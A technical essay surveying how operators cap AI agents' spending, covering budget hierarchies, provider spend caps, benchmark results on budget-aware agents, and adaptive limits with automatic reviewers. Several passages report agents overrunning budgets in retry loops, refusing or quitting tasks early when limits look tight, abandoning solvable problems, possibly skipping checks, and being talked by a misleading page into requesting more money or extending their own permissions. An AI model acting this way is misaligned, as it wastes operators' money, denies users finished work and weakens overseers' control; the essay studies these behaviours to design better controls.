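In *Agent Contracts*, a parent agent divides its budget among its children, whose shares must not total more than the parent has. The parent usually reserves 10% to 15% for coordination and unexpected needs. It can divide the rest equally, in proportion to each task's expected difficulty, or according to what the children request.

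For example, a parent agent with 100,000 tokens might keep 10,000 in a shared pool and give its three children 45,000, 30,000 and 15,000. If the first child finishes after using 25,000, its other 20,000 return to the pool. The pool then holds 30,000 tokens, which the parent can give to a child that needs more.

Ye and Tan, who designed the system, tested it on 50 research topics with a team of three agents and a total budget of 100,000 tokens. The shares never added up to more than the total, which shows that the software divided the budget correctly, but a child can still exceed its share during a call. The agent that used 56,000 tokens instead of 40,000 was in this test. Its 16,000-token overshoot would have exceeded the entire recommended reserve, so the team could have gone over its total if the other agents had used their full shares.

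*Agent libOS* charges each use to the agent responsible and to every agent above it in the chain. Suppose a parent has 100,000 tokens, its child has 60,000, and the child's own child has 40,000. If this grandchild uses 30,000, all three balances fall by 30,000:

| | Parent | Child | Grandchild |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100,000 | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| The grandchild uses 30,000 | 70,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
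| The child uses 25,000 | 45,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

The grandchild now has 10,000 tokens of its own, but it can't make a call that needs 8,000 because the child above it has only 5,000. An agent therefore can't get more tokens by starting more agents. This rule would keep the children's spending within the parent's total even if their limits added up to more than that, but one child could then leave another with fewer tokens than its limit allows.

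Khan observed that kind of imbalance when four agents shared a pool of five cents. They spent four cents in total but made 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls, because the pool was first come, first served. Giving each agent a separate share prevents this, but a share may be too small to cover even one reservation, as happened in the test with three agents.

Agents can still overspend under these systems. *Agent libOS* does not count money. It also counts a call and its automatic retries as one call, so the provider may bill for more requests than the budget records. Khan's tool keeps each budget inside one running program. If a company runs copies of that program on two servers, each copy has its own counter, and together they can spend twice the intended amount. To prevent this, the company would need a shared counter that both servers check.

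### Should hard caps be the default?

None of these methods protects an operator who never sets a limit, and agent software from Docker and Anthropic sets none by default. Willison (2026) argues in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* that pay-per-use services should stop at a monthly limit unless the customer deliberately removes it. AI agents make it easy for people to start paid services they don't fully understand, and a warning email doesn't stop charges from growing while the customer is asleep.

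The main objection is that a cutoff can break a live service. A shop whose website stops during a sale may lose more in an hour than it would have paid in extra charges. Willison replies that most businesses and individuals would rather have errors than an unexpected bill of more than $10,000. A customer who disagrees could tick a clearly worded box to remove the cap and accept responsibility for the charges.

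This seems right for personal projects and new accounts, where the bill is usually the larger risk, but less clearly right for a hospital or an online shop. Someone also has to choose the default amount, and a cap of $100 might be generous for a hobbyist but stop a busy company within minutes. A provider could ask customers to set a figure when they sign up, which would at least make an unlimited budget a deliberate choice.

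The damage also depends on how the cutoff stops spending. Google Cloud says customers used to build their own cutoffs from destructive measures, such as disconnecting an account's payment method. Its newer spend caps pause requests to a service but leave the customer's resources in place, and customers can suspend the cap to resume traffic.

Google Cloud introduced spend caps in July 2026. Its *Manage spend cap budgets* lists four eligible services, two that provide AI models and two that run customers' programs. Each cap covers one service in one project for a calendar month. An agent that uses several services therefore needs several caps, and no cap covers charges from other cloud services.

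FinOps Weekly's *GCP Updates 2026-07-30* (2026) describes Google Cloud's spend cap budgets as a preview feature and says they act on estimated costs rather than waiting for the final bill. The Japanese reseller G-gen, which tried the feature, explains in *Spend cap budgetsで意図しない課金を防ぐ* (2026) that Google blocks new requests once spending reaches 100% of the cap and keeps blocking them until the customer lifts the cap manually.

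A faulty cap can interrupt a service that is well within its budget. In a post on Google's developer forum, *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED "monthly spending cap exceeded" despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), a user reports that the Gemini API refused requests for about 15 hours, although the account page showed only ¥9,089 of spending. This is a single report, and the cause is unknown. Billing errors can also make people want a cap. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* (2026) reports that a bug billed some developers more than $70,000 for services they had never used. Google added monthly caps for Gemini API projects seven months later, in March 2026.

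AWS announced its own monthly spending limit in September 2026. According to the announcement that Willison quotes, once a project reaches the limit, AWS pauses it for the rest of the month. At the time, AWS was offering the limit to only a small number of customers.

The model providers' limits vary too. Khan notes that Anthropic lets customers set a spending limit for each workspace, a subdivision of a company's account. The software company Torii (2026) reports that OpenAI removed its hard caps on API spending earlier in 2026 and brought them back on 22 July. If so, operators who relied on these caps would have needed another limit in the meantime.

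Most of these caps are monthly and cover a whole project or account, so they work best alongside a smaller cap on each run, such as Avilla's session budget. If the accounting agent had shared a project with a $5,000 monthly cap, it could have spent all of it in about six minutes. The cap would have saved the company around $45,000, but every other agent in the project would have stopped too.

Torii also points out that Google can limit a team's spending on Gemini but can't see how much the team spends on Claude. If a company sets a $1,000 cap with each of three providers, its agents can spend $3,000 in total. To enforce a single $1,000 limit, the company has to run its own counter across all three providers and reserve money against that limit before each paid call.

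## Do agents keep to a budget they are told about?

A counter outside the agent can stop a run at the budget limit, but it can't make the agent finish the work first. An agent that reaches the limit halfway through a repair may have produced nothing usable. If the agent knows the limit, it can try to plan its work to fit.

Planning within a budget takes three abilities. The agent has to obey the limit by finishing or giving up in time. It has to forecast how much the rest of the task will use. If several tasks share one budget, it also has to decide how much each one gets. Researchers have tested these abilities separately, and agents perform unevenly on all three.

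### Token limits in the prompt

The early tests gave a model one question, no tools, and a request to keep its reasoning under a certain number of tokens. *Agent Contracts* summarises TALE, a 2025 method of this kind that cut token use by 68% and lowered accuracy by less than 5%. But models often exceeded tight limits, and a limit that is too tight can make the output longer. *From Long to Lean* (2025) also describes this effect, which is known as token elasticity.

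Newer models still treat such a limit loosely. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test of the small model Qwen3-8B on school mathematics problems. When asked for 256 tokens of reasoning, the model used 433 (69% more). When asked for 1,024, it used 735 (28% fewer). Quadrupling the requested length increased the reasoning by only 70% and left accuracy about the same. The length of the reasoning seems to depend more on the problem than on the number in the prompt.

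One remedy is to remind the model of its budget as it works. *BudgetThinker* (2025) inserts a marker into the model's output each time it has used another fixed fraction of its budget. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and eight markers, the model gets a reminder every 250 tokens. The model needs training to respond to the markers.

An agent's budget has to last for many turns, and it may count tool calls as well as tokens. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen3.5 models to work within such budgets. Most of the tasks came from AppWorld, which tests agents on writing code to carry out everyday requests. Before training, both models struggled to succeed within budget, even though they saw their total and remaining budget at every turn. Training that penalised going over budget made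 them stay within budget more often and succeed within it more often, including at budget sizes they had not met in training.

The choice of penalty matters. Suppose an agent near its limit can stop, or take one more step that has probability p of completing the task within budget and will otherwise overspend. One of the rewards that Lamb and colleagues tested gives 1 for success within budget and 0 for everything else. Under that rule, the extra step is worth p and stopping is worth nothing, so the agent should always take the step. Another reward gives −1 for any overspending. The step is then worth

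p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

so the agent should take it only if p is more than one half. This second reward generally produced the best compliance, but a penalty that grew smoothly with the size of the overspend most often led to the most successes within budget. An operator who trains an agent this way has to choose between more completed tasks and fewer overruns.

### Telling an agent how many searches remain

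Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, studied agents with two tools, one to search the web and one to open pages. Their main test was BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. Each tool had its own cap, and a program outside the agent ended the run when the agent reached either cap. The standard agent was not told its caps.

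Giving this agent a larger search budget had little effect. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it averaged 13.77 searches per question under a cap of 30 and 14.24 under a cap of 100. It usually stopped because it had settled on an answer or was stuck. Under a cap of 50, fewer than 1% of questions reached the limit, so raising the cap further could hardly have helped.

Liu and colleagues then added a display that showed the agent, after every tool result, how many times it had used each tool and how many uses remained. They also advised it for each stage of its budget. With at least 70% left, the advice was to try three to five varied searches at once. With 10% to 30% left, it was to make one precise search to check a single fact or settle on an answer.

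| Agent, using Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cap per tool | Searches per question | Correct answers | Cost per question | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | 7.87 | 10.3% | 5.2 cents | 50 cents |
| Standard | 30 | 13.77 | 10.5% | 8.0 cents | 76 cents |
| Standard | 100 | 14.24 | 12.6% | 9.9 cents | 79 cents |
| With the display | 10 | 8.48 | 12.8% | 6.8 cents | 53 cents |

With the display and a cap of 10, the agent matched the standard agent's accuracy at a cap of 100 and cost 31% less. But at the same cap of 10, the display raised the total cost by 31% and the cost per correct answer slightly, because the agent got more correct answers mainly by using more of its allowance.

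Liu and colleagues tested three models on three sets of questions with a cap of 100, and accuracy rose by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points in all nine combinations. The agent received the countdown and the advice together, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

The display helped far more in programming. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults, an agent using Gemini 3 Flash fixed 36.8% of them under a cap of 50 tool calls. With the display, it fixed 55.4%, using nearly the same number of calls at about the same cost. Under a cap of 70, the display raised the rate by only seven points, from 63% to 70%. A likely explanation is that the tighter cap ended many runs before the agent had submitted a repair, and the display helped it submit one in time.

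Liu and colleagues also built a more elaborate system, BATS, around the same display. The agent keeps a checklist of possible approaches and records how much of the budget each has used. When it proposes an answer, a separate step checks the answer against every condition in the question. That step then uses the result and the remaining budget to determine whether to accept the answer, continue or try another approach. If budget remains after an answer is accepted, the agent starts again. At the end, a model picks the best answer.

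With a cap of 100, BATS answered 24.6% of the BrowseComp questions correctly, about twice the standard agent's score. It made about 87 searches per question and cost about $1.10 per question, eleven times as much as the standard agent, so each correct answer cost around $4.50. A fairer comparison is with a standard agent that runs repeatedly and takes a majority vote. On a Chinese set of questions, a version of BATS that stopped at its first accepted answer got over 37% right for about 23 cents a question, while majority voting cost more than 50 cents a question to do about as well. The planning and checking in BATS therefore seem to improve results beyond what the extra searches contribute.

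### Forecasting the rest of a task

An agent that knows it has 20,000 tokens left still has to judge whether they will be enough. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BAGEN*. They recorded complete runs without a budget, then replayed each run up to a certain turn, showed the same model what it had used so far, and asked how much more it would need. The model could give a range or answer "impossible". Asking during a replay kept the resources used for forecasting separate from those used for the task.

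A model could always be right by giving an enormous range, so the score also rewards precision. If the run really used R more tokens and the model's range went from L to H, the score is

1 − (H − L) ÷ R

when R lies inside the range, with a minimum of zero, and zero when it lies outside. If the true figure is 1,000 tokens, a range of 800 to 1,200 scores 0.6, while a range of 500 to 1,500 scores nothing.

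Lin and colleagues tested five models on four kinds of task. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, Search-R1 has questions that need several searches, SWE-bench has software faults to fix, and the warehouse task requires the agent to manage stock for 24 weeks with limited money, time and space. The table gives the share of forecasts in which the true figure fell inside the model's range, counting only successful runs.

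| Model | SWE-bench | Search-R1 | Sokoban | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.3% | 23.1% | 46.4% | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 36.5% | 45.1% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 20.7% | 8.8% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 44.3% | 21.4% | 36.0% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.5% | 0.0% | 10.8% | 17.3% |

Only one of the 20 figures reaches one half. For every model on every task, forecasts were too low more often than too high. Models that were better at the tasks were not reliably better at forecasting (the correlation was about 0.35). For example, Opus solved the most Search-R1 questions, but Sonnet's forecast ranges were right more often.

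A simple calculation sometimes predicts an agent's remaining spending as well as a model does. If the agent has spent $30,000 in the first three of twelve turns, a program can assume the same rate and predict another $90,000. In the warehouse task, the models usually beat this method at predicting how much space they would need, but often not at predicting cost.

The models were also slow to recognise failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still expected to succeed more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their forecasts dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. "Impossible" counts as the correct answer whenever the recorded run failed, even if another attempt might have worked.

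Late warnings can still save tokens. Lin and colleagues calculated that ending each run the first time the model answered "impossible" would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The saving was largest for GPT-5.2 Instant, which also gave the most false alarms, answering "impossible" in 6.6% of its forecasts on runs that went on to succeed. Search-R1 runs were so short that stopping them early would have saved almost nothing.

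Training improves a model's predictions of whether it will succeed much more than its predictions of how much it will need. A small Qwen model correctly predicted whether it would solve a Sokoban puzzle 25.5% of the time before training and about 90% afterwards. The ranges it gave for the amount needed contained the true figure 10.5% of the time before training and 47% afterwards. Results on other tasks ran from 79% for warehouse costs to zero for SWE-bench, and a model trained on one task kept only 17% to 36% of its score on another. An operator would probably have to train a forecaster on the kind of work the agent does.

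### Sharing one budget among six problems

When tasks share a budget, every token the agent uses on one is unavailable for the others. In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models contests of six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning. Every contest had three easy problems, two medium and one hard, in random order and without difficulty labels. The researchers judged each problem's difficulty by how much text three of the tested models wrote, on average, when given only that problem.

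Each budget was 20% or 80% of what the same model used on a contest without a limit, so a model that had used 50,000 tokens would get 10,000 or 40,000. In one version, the model wrote its answers under a token limit. In the other, it worked as an agent with a limit on actions and a running display of how many remained.

Wang and colleagues ran every problem separately, five times at each of several budget levels, to find out what a better division could have achieved. They then calculated which combination of levels would give the most correct answers within the contest's total budget. Across six models, three subjects, two budget sizes and both versions, this ideal division did better than the model's own in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. Without tools, the average difference was 1.16 correct answers out of six.

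These are the scores for programming when the models worked as agents:

| Model | Actual score, 20% budget | Ideal, 20% budget | Actual score, 80% budget | Ideal, 80% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.60 | 4.90 | 4.10 | 5.53 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2.78 | 2.96 | 4.72 | 5.46 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.02 | 3.90 | 4.06 | 5.06 |
| Hy-3 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.38 | 3.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.92 | 2.00 | 4.80 | 5.53 |
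| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.24 | 3.56 | 4.52 | 5.08 |

No agent could reliably achieve the ideal scores, because calculating them requires results that nobody has at the start. With only five runs per level, the calculation also favours problems on which the model got lucky. The size of the gap is therefore less informative than the evidence about how the models lost points.

The models used their budget on problems as they came instead of choosing among them. Without tools, every model did worse on the last problem than on the first, although the order was random. With the smaller budget, the first problem took between 20.5% and 52.9% of the output, when an even share would be 16.7%.

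With the larger budget and no tools, three or four of the six models would have done better by splitting the budget equally across problems than they did with their own division (Wang and colleagues give both figures). With the smaller budget, an equal split would have given some models far too few tokens per problem. GPT-5.5, for example, would have had 38 tokens for each mathematics problem.

Seeing their remaining budget did not necessarily make agents change strategy. Four of the six substantially changed strategy in response to new evidence in 38.5% to 63.4% of their runs, and GPT-5.5 and Hy-3 never did. For four models, the most common reason the smaller budget made them miss a problem they could have solved was that they had spent it on other problems.

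Simple rules imposed from outside helped with some of this. Wang and colleagues required three of the agents to try every problem once before taking a second step that counted against the budget on any of them. In programming, DeepSeek's score rose from 2.60 to 4.10, and the other two also improved. But Hy-3's score in abstract reasoning fell from 1.22 to 0.48. A quick attempt may reveal very little about an abstract puzzle, whereas in programming it produces test results that show whether more work is worthwhile.

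### Stopping early and cutting corners

A visible limit could also make an agent give up too soon. Anthropic warns in the documentation for its token countdown that its model Claude may refuse a task, do a much smaller version of it or stop with a partial result if the budget is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of programming. Claude can also finish early if the operator's program subtracts resent text that the countdown has already counted, because Claude then sees a smaller budget than it really has.

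Something similar has happened with the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended tasks too early as it approached this limit, a habit known as "context anxiety". The engineers added a workaround, but Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have the habit, so the workaround was no longer useful. In another post, Anthropic describes models reacting to what they believe the limit is, so a mistaken belief could be enough to cause the problem.

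In the contests of Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 also often abandoned a problem after making some progress when they had the larger budget. This accounted for 67% and 55%, respectively, of the problems they missed but should have been able to solve. They stopped even though the countdown showed that they had actions left. It is unclear whether the countdown caused them to stop, because no group of agents worked under the same limit without seeing it.

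Seeing a generous balance can instead lead agents to make more calls. In the programming test by Liu and colleagues, agents with a cap of 70 made slightly more calls when they could see the balance (55.1 instead of 53.6). In a customer service test with a cap of 10, agents that could see the balance made fewer calls (5.4 instead of 6.3), but their success rate, by the test's own measure, rose from 47.8% to 55.5%.

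There is less evidence about whether agents cut corners, because these experiments scored final results and did not record whether agents skipped tests or took riskier actions as the budget ran down. The best clues come from experiments that changed how much an agent checks its work. When Liu and colleagues removed the checking step from the version of BATS that stops at its first accepted answer, its BrowseComp score fell from 18.7% to 15.4%. Wang and colleagues added a rule that limited repeated checks of an unchanged answer, and scores rose in abstract reasoning but fell in programming. An agent that saves money by checking less may therefore do just as well on one task but submit broken code on another. If untested code goes straight into a live system, the damage could be much greater than the savings.

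### Is an outside limit still necessary?

A program enforced the cap in every run that Liu and colleagues measured, so the improvements they found do not show that agents can do without a hard cap. The training results from Lamb and colleagues are more relevant, because most of the rewards they used let the agent exceed its budget and learn from the penalty. Their agents learned to stay within budget more often, but this does not limit how far an agent goes over when it fails. An agent that keeps to its budget in 99% of 1,000 runs still exceeds it in ten, and one of those could be a retry loop like the accounting agent's 15,000 calls.

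Forecasting errors make this worse. An agent that keeps failing is likely to spend the most, and Lin and colleagues found that models in failing runs usually kept expecting to succeed. An agent's own judgement is therefore least reliable when a limit matters most. Anthropic says Claude may also exceed its budget when stopping an action halfway would cause more trouble than finishing it. That may be the right decision for a database update, but it means the countdown cannot guarantee a maximum bill.

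An agent that can't see its cap wastes work. In the programming test with 50 calls, telling the agent about its cap led to about 93 more repairs out of 500 than enforcing the same cap without telling it. An operator can enforce a cap and show the agent a somewhat lower one, which leaves room for a last test and a report.

Anthropic recommends combining its countdown with `max_tokens`, a setting that cuts off the model's output at a fixed length. But `max_tokens` applies to each request separately, so an agent that makes 100 requests with a setting of 64,000 could generate 6.4 million tokens. The operator therefore also needs a counter that covers the whole run.

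## When should a budget be fixed, and when should it adapt?

A fixed budget is set before the run starts and stays the same throughout. An adaptive budget changes as the agent works, in response to a signal such as server load, progress or reputation. Fixed budgets suit tasks that all need about the same amount. When needs vary widely, an adaptive budget can waste less, but only if its signal is reliable.

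### The case for each

If every run has a hard cap of $2, the operator knows before the first run starts that 1,000 runs can cost at most $2,000. Fixed caps are also easy to audit, because an auditor needs only the cap and the spending record. With an adaptive budget, the auditor also has to check every change and the signal behind it. Finally, an agent can't get a fixed cap raised by asking. A system that considers requests for more money will sometimes grant a bad one, especially if a misleading web page has convinced the agent that it needs the money.

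The drawback of a fixed budget is that one number has to suit every task. *Agent Contracts* and similar systems leave that number to the operator, who usually has to estimate it from past runs. *Trident* (2026), a security design for agents that counts bits of information instead of dollars, sets its caps at the 95th percentile of completed runs without attacks, so about one in twenty of those runs would have exceeded the cap. Depending on the model, the caps were 39 to 88 bits for one of its two budgets and 10 to 23 for the other, so an operator who changes models needs new caps. *Trident* also replays recorded runs with both budgets capped at 32 bits, which is tighter for the first budget but looser for the second. Compared with no caps, this lowered task success under attack by about 5 percentage points with one model and by 8 to 15 with the others.

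An adaptive budget can start small and increase for the few tasks that need more. But the signal used to identify those tasks may be wrong, and someone may be able to manipulate it.

### A worked example

In an invented workload of 105 runs, 90 need 20 calls each to complete their tasks, 10 need 200 each, and 5 would never finish. The operator can't tell the three kinds apart at the start. A call counts as wasted if its run ends without completing the task.

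| Policy | Tasks completed | Total calls | Wasted calls | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 50 | 90 | 2,550 | 750 | 0 |
| Cap of 200 | 100 | 4,800 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Cap of 50, with a review before any extension to 200 | 100 | 4,050 | 250 | 15 |

Under the cap of 50, the ten long tasks and the five hopeless runs use 50 calls each and achieve nothing. The cap of 200 lets the long tasks finish, but each hopeless run wastes 200 calls. A perfect reviewer would extend the ten long tasks and stop the five hopeless runs at 50 calls.

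The reviews save 750 calls compared with the cap of 200. If each review uses as many resources as 50 calls, the 15 reviews cancel the saving.

A real reviewer also makes mistakes. Let p be the share of long tasks that the reviewer wrongly stops, and q the share of hopeless runs that the reviewer wrongly extends. Then, on average,

- completed tasks = 100 − 10p;
- wasted calls = 250 + 500p + 750q.

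If the reviewer is wrong a fifth of the time in both directions, the policy completes 98 tasks and wastes 500 calls. A reviewer who approves everything wastes 1,000 calls, the same as a plain cap of 200. One who is always wrong wastes 1,500, because the ten long tasks also stop unfinished at 50 calls each. Even if someone deceives the reviewer, the total can't exceed the plain cap's 4,800 calls, because no run can pass 200.

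Counting calls understates the waste in long runs, because later calls resend more text. The cap of 200 wastes a third more calls than the cap of 50, but more than five times as much input if each call adds the same amount of text. Discounts for cached text narrow the gap in dollars. *TurnCost* (2026) estimates that if caching works almost perfectly, charging full price for all input overstates the cost of a coding agent's run about sevenfold.

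### How often reviewers are wrong

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, measured both kinds of error for an automatic reviewer. They trained a small language model to predict whether a run would fail, given the coding task and the agent's last eight steps. They compared it with a rule based only on the number of steps, which is essentially a fixed cap, and tuned both to stop the same share of the runs that would have succeeded.

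With Qwen3.6-27B as the agent and a 5% limit on wrong stops, the trained reviewer caught 30.5% of failing runs and saved 20.4% of all tokens, while the step count caught 19.8% and saved 11.4%. At a 25% limit, the reviewer caught 68.3% of failing runs and saved 49.0% of tokens, compared with 50.9% and 33.7% for the step count.

The next table applies the trained reviewer's error rates to the invented workload. This is only an illustration, since the reviewer checked runs repeatedly instead of once after 50 calls.

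| Reviewer | Long tasks wrongly stopped | Hopeless runs wrongly extended | Tasks completed | Total calls | Wasted calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 100 | 4,050 | 250 |
| Trained, cautious setting | 5% | 69.5% | 99.5 | 4,496 | 796 |
| Trained, strict setting | 25% | 31.7% | 97.5 | 3,913 | 613 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 100% | 100 | 4,800 | 1,000 |

The cautious reviewer keeps nearly all the long tasks but removes only about a fifth of the waste under a cap of 200. The strict reviewer saves 887 calls in total but loses 2.5 tasks, so it is worth using only if a finished long task is worth less than about 355 calls, not counting the resources used by the reviews.

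Other automatic reviewers make errors too. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports a predictor that ended 45% of runs early on one test of tool use and was right about 84% of those. On another such test, it ended 37% of runs early and was right about 90% of those. The method in *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lets the operator choose what share of the runs that would succeed must be allowed to finish, but it reads the model's internal activity, which customers of a commercial model usually can't see. Asking the agent whether it will succeed is a poor substitute, because Lin and colleagues found that failing agents usually predict success.

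*StopLoss* (2026) evaluates reviewers by the cost per remaining success, including the cost of monitoring. An operator should also consider the number of successes. In the invented workload, the cap of 50 uses 28 calls per completed task and the perfect reviewer uses 40.5, so an operator who considered only this measure would choose the cap and abandon every long task.

### Additive increase and multiplicative decrease

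The best-known adaptive rule comes from computer networks. Senders that share a line don't know how much it can carry, and they learn that it is congested only when data arrives late or goes missing. Each sender therefore limits how much data it has in transit, and keeps adjusting that limit w:

- if there is no congestion, the new limit is w + a;
- if there is congestion, the new limit is b × w, where b is between 0 and 1.

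Engineers call this additive increase and multiplicative decrease. In TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, the classic values are a = 1 and b = 0.5, according to *Fair and Efficient TCP Access in the IEEE 802.11 Infrastructure* (2008). An early report on the rule, *Congestion Avoidance in Computer Networks with a Connectionless Network Layer*, recommended a gentler cut, to 0.875 of the old limit. Some later versions of TCP increase the limit along a curve instead.

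Suppose two agents share a service that can handle 20 requests at once. Agent A starts with a limit of 16 and agent B with 4. Each agent raises its limit by 1 every round and halves it when the two limits add up to more than 20.

| Moment | Agent A | Agent B | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16 | 4 | 20 | 12 |
| After 1 increase | 17 | 5 | 22 | 12 |
| After the first cut | 8.5 | 2.5 | 11 | 6 |
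| After 5 increases | 13.5 | 7.5 | 21 | 6 |
| After the second cut | 6.75 | 3.75 | 10.5 | 3 |
| After 5 increases | 11.75 | 8.75 | 20.5 | 3 |
| After the third cut | 5.88 | 4.38 | 10.25 | 1.5 |

Adding the same amount to both limits leaves the gap unchanged, and halving both limits halves it, so the agents approach equal shares. If they subtracted a fixed amount instead of halving, the gap would stay at 12. If they still halved their limits but increased them by multiplying instead of adding, A would keep four times B's share.

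This result assumes that both agents adjust their limits equally often. A limit adjusted every second would grow faster than one adjusted every ten seconds. The result also assumes that both agents follow the rule, since an agent that never halves its limit takes capacity from the one that does. An outside program can enforce the rule by setting the agents' limits itself. *NetFence* (2010), a defence against floods of network traffic, uses the same rule to set each sender's rate limit.

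The congestion signal usually comes from the service, through slow responses or errors. If the signal misses an overload, the service's owner and other users suffer. If it gives a false alarm, the agent's operator waits longer than necessary. The rule also doesn't limit total use, so an agent stuck in a loop would receive a larger and larger allowance as long as the service showed no sign of strain.

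*CONCUR* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule to decide how many agents to run at once on an operator's own graphics processors, which keep each agent's earlier text in fast memory. When too many agents run, the system has to discard some of that text and process it again later. CONCUR adds two agents when less than 20% of the memory is in use. It halves the number of agents when more than 50% is in use and the text the system needs is seldom there. Otherwise it leaves the number unchanged.

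The CONCUR paper reports that, with the model Qwen3-32B on two processors, CONCUR was 1.5 to 2.9 times as fast as the best of four fixed limits (30, 32, 64 and 128 agents). No fixed limit suited the whole job, because each agent's text grew as it worked and a limit that was safe at the start later became too high.

An adaptive rule still has fixed numbers that someone has to choose well. On eight processors, the job took 1,480 seconds with no control and 362 with CONCUR's chosen thresholds. Lowering the 20% threshold to 10% increased the time to 2,894 seconds, almost twice as long as with no control.

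### Limits on spending speed

A spending-speed limit controls how fast an agent uses its money. The simplest version is a fixed rate limit, such as $10 an hour. An adaptive version recalculates the allowance from what remains:

allowed spending per hour = remaining budget ÷ remaining hours.

An agent with $240 for a day starts with an allowance of $10 an hour. If the operator permits a temporary burst and the agent spends $120 in the first six hours, its allowance for the other 18 hours falls to $6.67 an hour. If it spends only $24 in those six hours, the allowance rises to $12 an hour.

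AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends slowing agents down as they approach a daily budget, and hard cutoffs for single sessions that run out of control. Slowing a looping agent only makes it waste money more slowly, so the cutoff is still necessary. But a cutoff is a poor response to a busy afternoon when every agent is doing useful work.

The signal is the operator's own spending record, which the agent can't falsify if the counter runs outside the agent. But anyone who can give the agent work can use up the allowance and slow the agent down for others. Setting the allowance too low makes users wait, while setting it too high means the operator pays for more of a mistake before someone notices.

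### Staged extensions

Under a staged extension, an agent starts with a small allowance and gets more if it runs out. Gao and Peng (2025), in *More with Less*, tested an automatic version on 100 software tasks with three models from 2025. They ran each agent without a limit to see how many turns it used, then set fixed caps at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of those turn counts. A staged agent started at one of these caps and received a single extension to the next if it ran out. All the agents with limits saw how many turns they had left.

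| Limit on turns | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 solved, $585 | 63 solved, $408 | 62 solved, $322 |
| Fixed, 50th percentile | 63 solved, $384 | 52 solved, $82 | 57 solved, $163 |
| Staged, 25th then 50th | 64 solved, $324 | 55 solved, $78 | 57 solved, $123 |
| Fixed, 75th percentile | 71 solved, $447 | 65 solved, $129 | 57 solved, $198 |
| Staged, 50th then 75th | 70 solved, $387 | 64 solved, $98 | 59 solved, $174 |

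In each case, the staged limit cost 6% to 24% less than a fixed cap with the same maximum and solved about as many tasks. Differences of one to three tasks in a hundred could easily be chance. For Claude, a staged limit that could reach the 75th percentile cost only $3 more than a fixed cap at the 50th and solved seven more tasks.

Gao and Peng attribute the savings to giving extra turns only to tasks that need them. This can't be the whole explanation, because unused turns cost nothing under a fixed cap either. The smaller initial limit probably also made the agents work more directly. In one case, Claude spent more than 30 of its fixed 64 turns on an elaborate test script and ran out before producing a repair. With 52 turns and an extension of 12, it succeeded. This benefit might shrink if an agent learned to expect the extension.

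Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *EET*, later tested a staged limit from the 25th to the 50th percentile on newer models. It lowered costs by 41.4% but also lowered the share of tasks solved by 10.7 percentage points on average. This result is closer to Gao and Peng's than it appears, because Guo and colleagues compared the staged limit with the agents' normal, looser limits. In Gao and Peng's test, agents under the same kind of staged limit also solved 5 to 11 fewer tasks than agents with no limit.

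Guo and colleagues' own method gives the agent a summary of a similar past task. Software picks that task, but the decision to stop depends on the model's confidence that its repair is complete. On the two agents where both methods could run, Guo and colleagues' method saved about 26% and left the success rate almost unchanged.

In Gao and Peng's version, the agent effectively controls the signal because it gets the extension by failing to finish. The operator then pays for the extension even if the run is hopeless. A reviewer can refuse to extend such runs, but may also stop a good one. *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026) describes similar options for an agent that needs to edit a file outside its permitted area. The system can forbid the edit, ask a person or another agent, or let the agent extend its own boundary and record why. The last option doesn't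 prevent a bad extension. Another agent could review requests more cheaply than a person, but a misleading document might deceive both agents.

The operator can also restart the agent instead of extending the run. Wang, Lyu and colleagues started a new run when their reviewer predicted failure, and offered it the old run's edits, which it could use or ignore. With the strict setting, Qwen3.6-27B solved 71.8% of tasks, up from 66.6%, but used 43.8% more tokens overall. Restarting without the edits raised the share of tasks solved only to 66.8%. Keeping the edits made wrong stops much less harmful, because most of the interrupted runs that would have succeeded still did so after the restart.

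### Allowances earned by record

A budget can also grow with an agent's reputation, much as IRLbot's page budget for a site grew when more domains linked to that site. An operator might give a new agent 50 calls a day and double its allowance after each month without a serious error. After five such months, the agent would have 1,600 calls a day.

The rule assumes that past work resembles future work. An agent may build a perfect record on easy tasks and then receive a hard one. A new version of the underlying model may behave differently but keep the old version's record. If outsiders can register agents, those outsiders can deliberately build a good record and then misuse the allowance, or abandon a bad record and start again under a new name.

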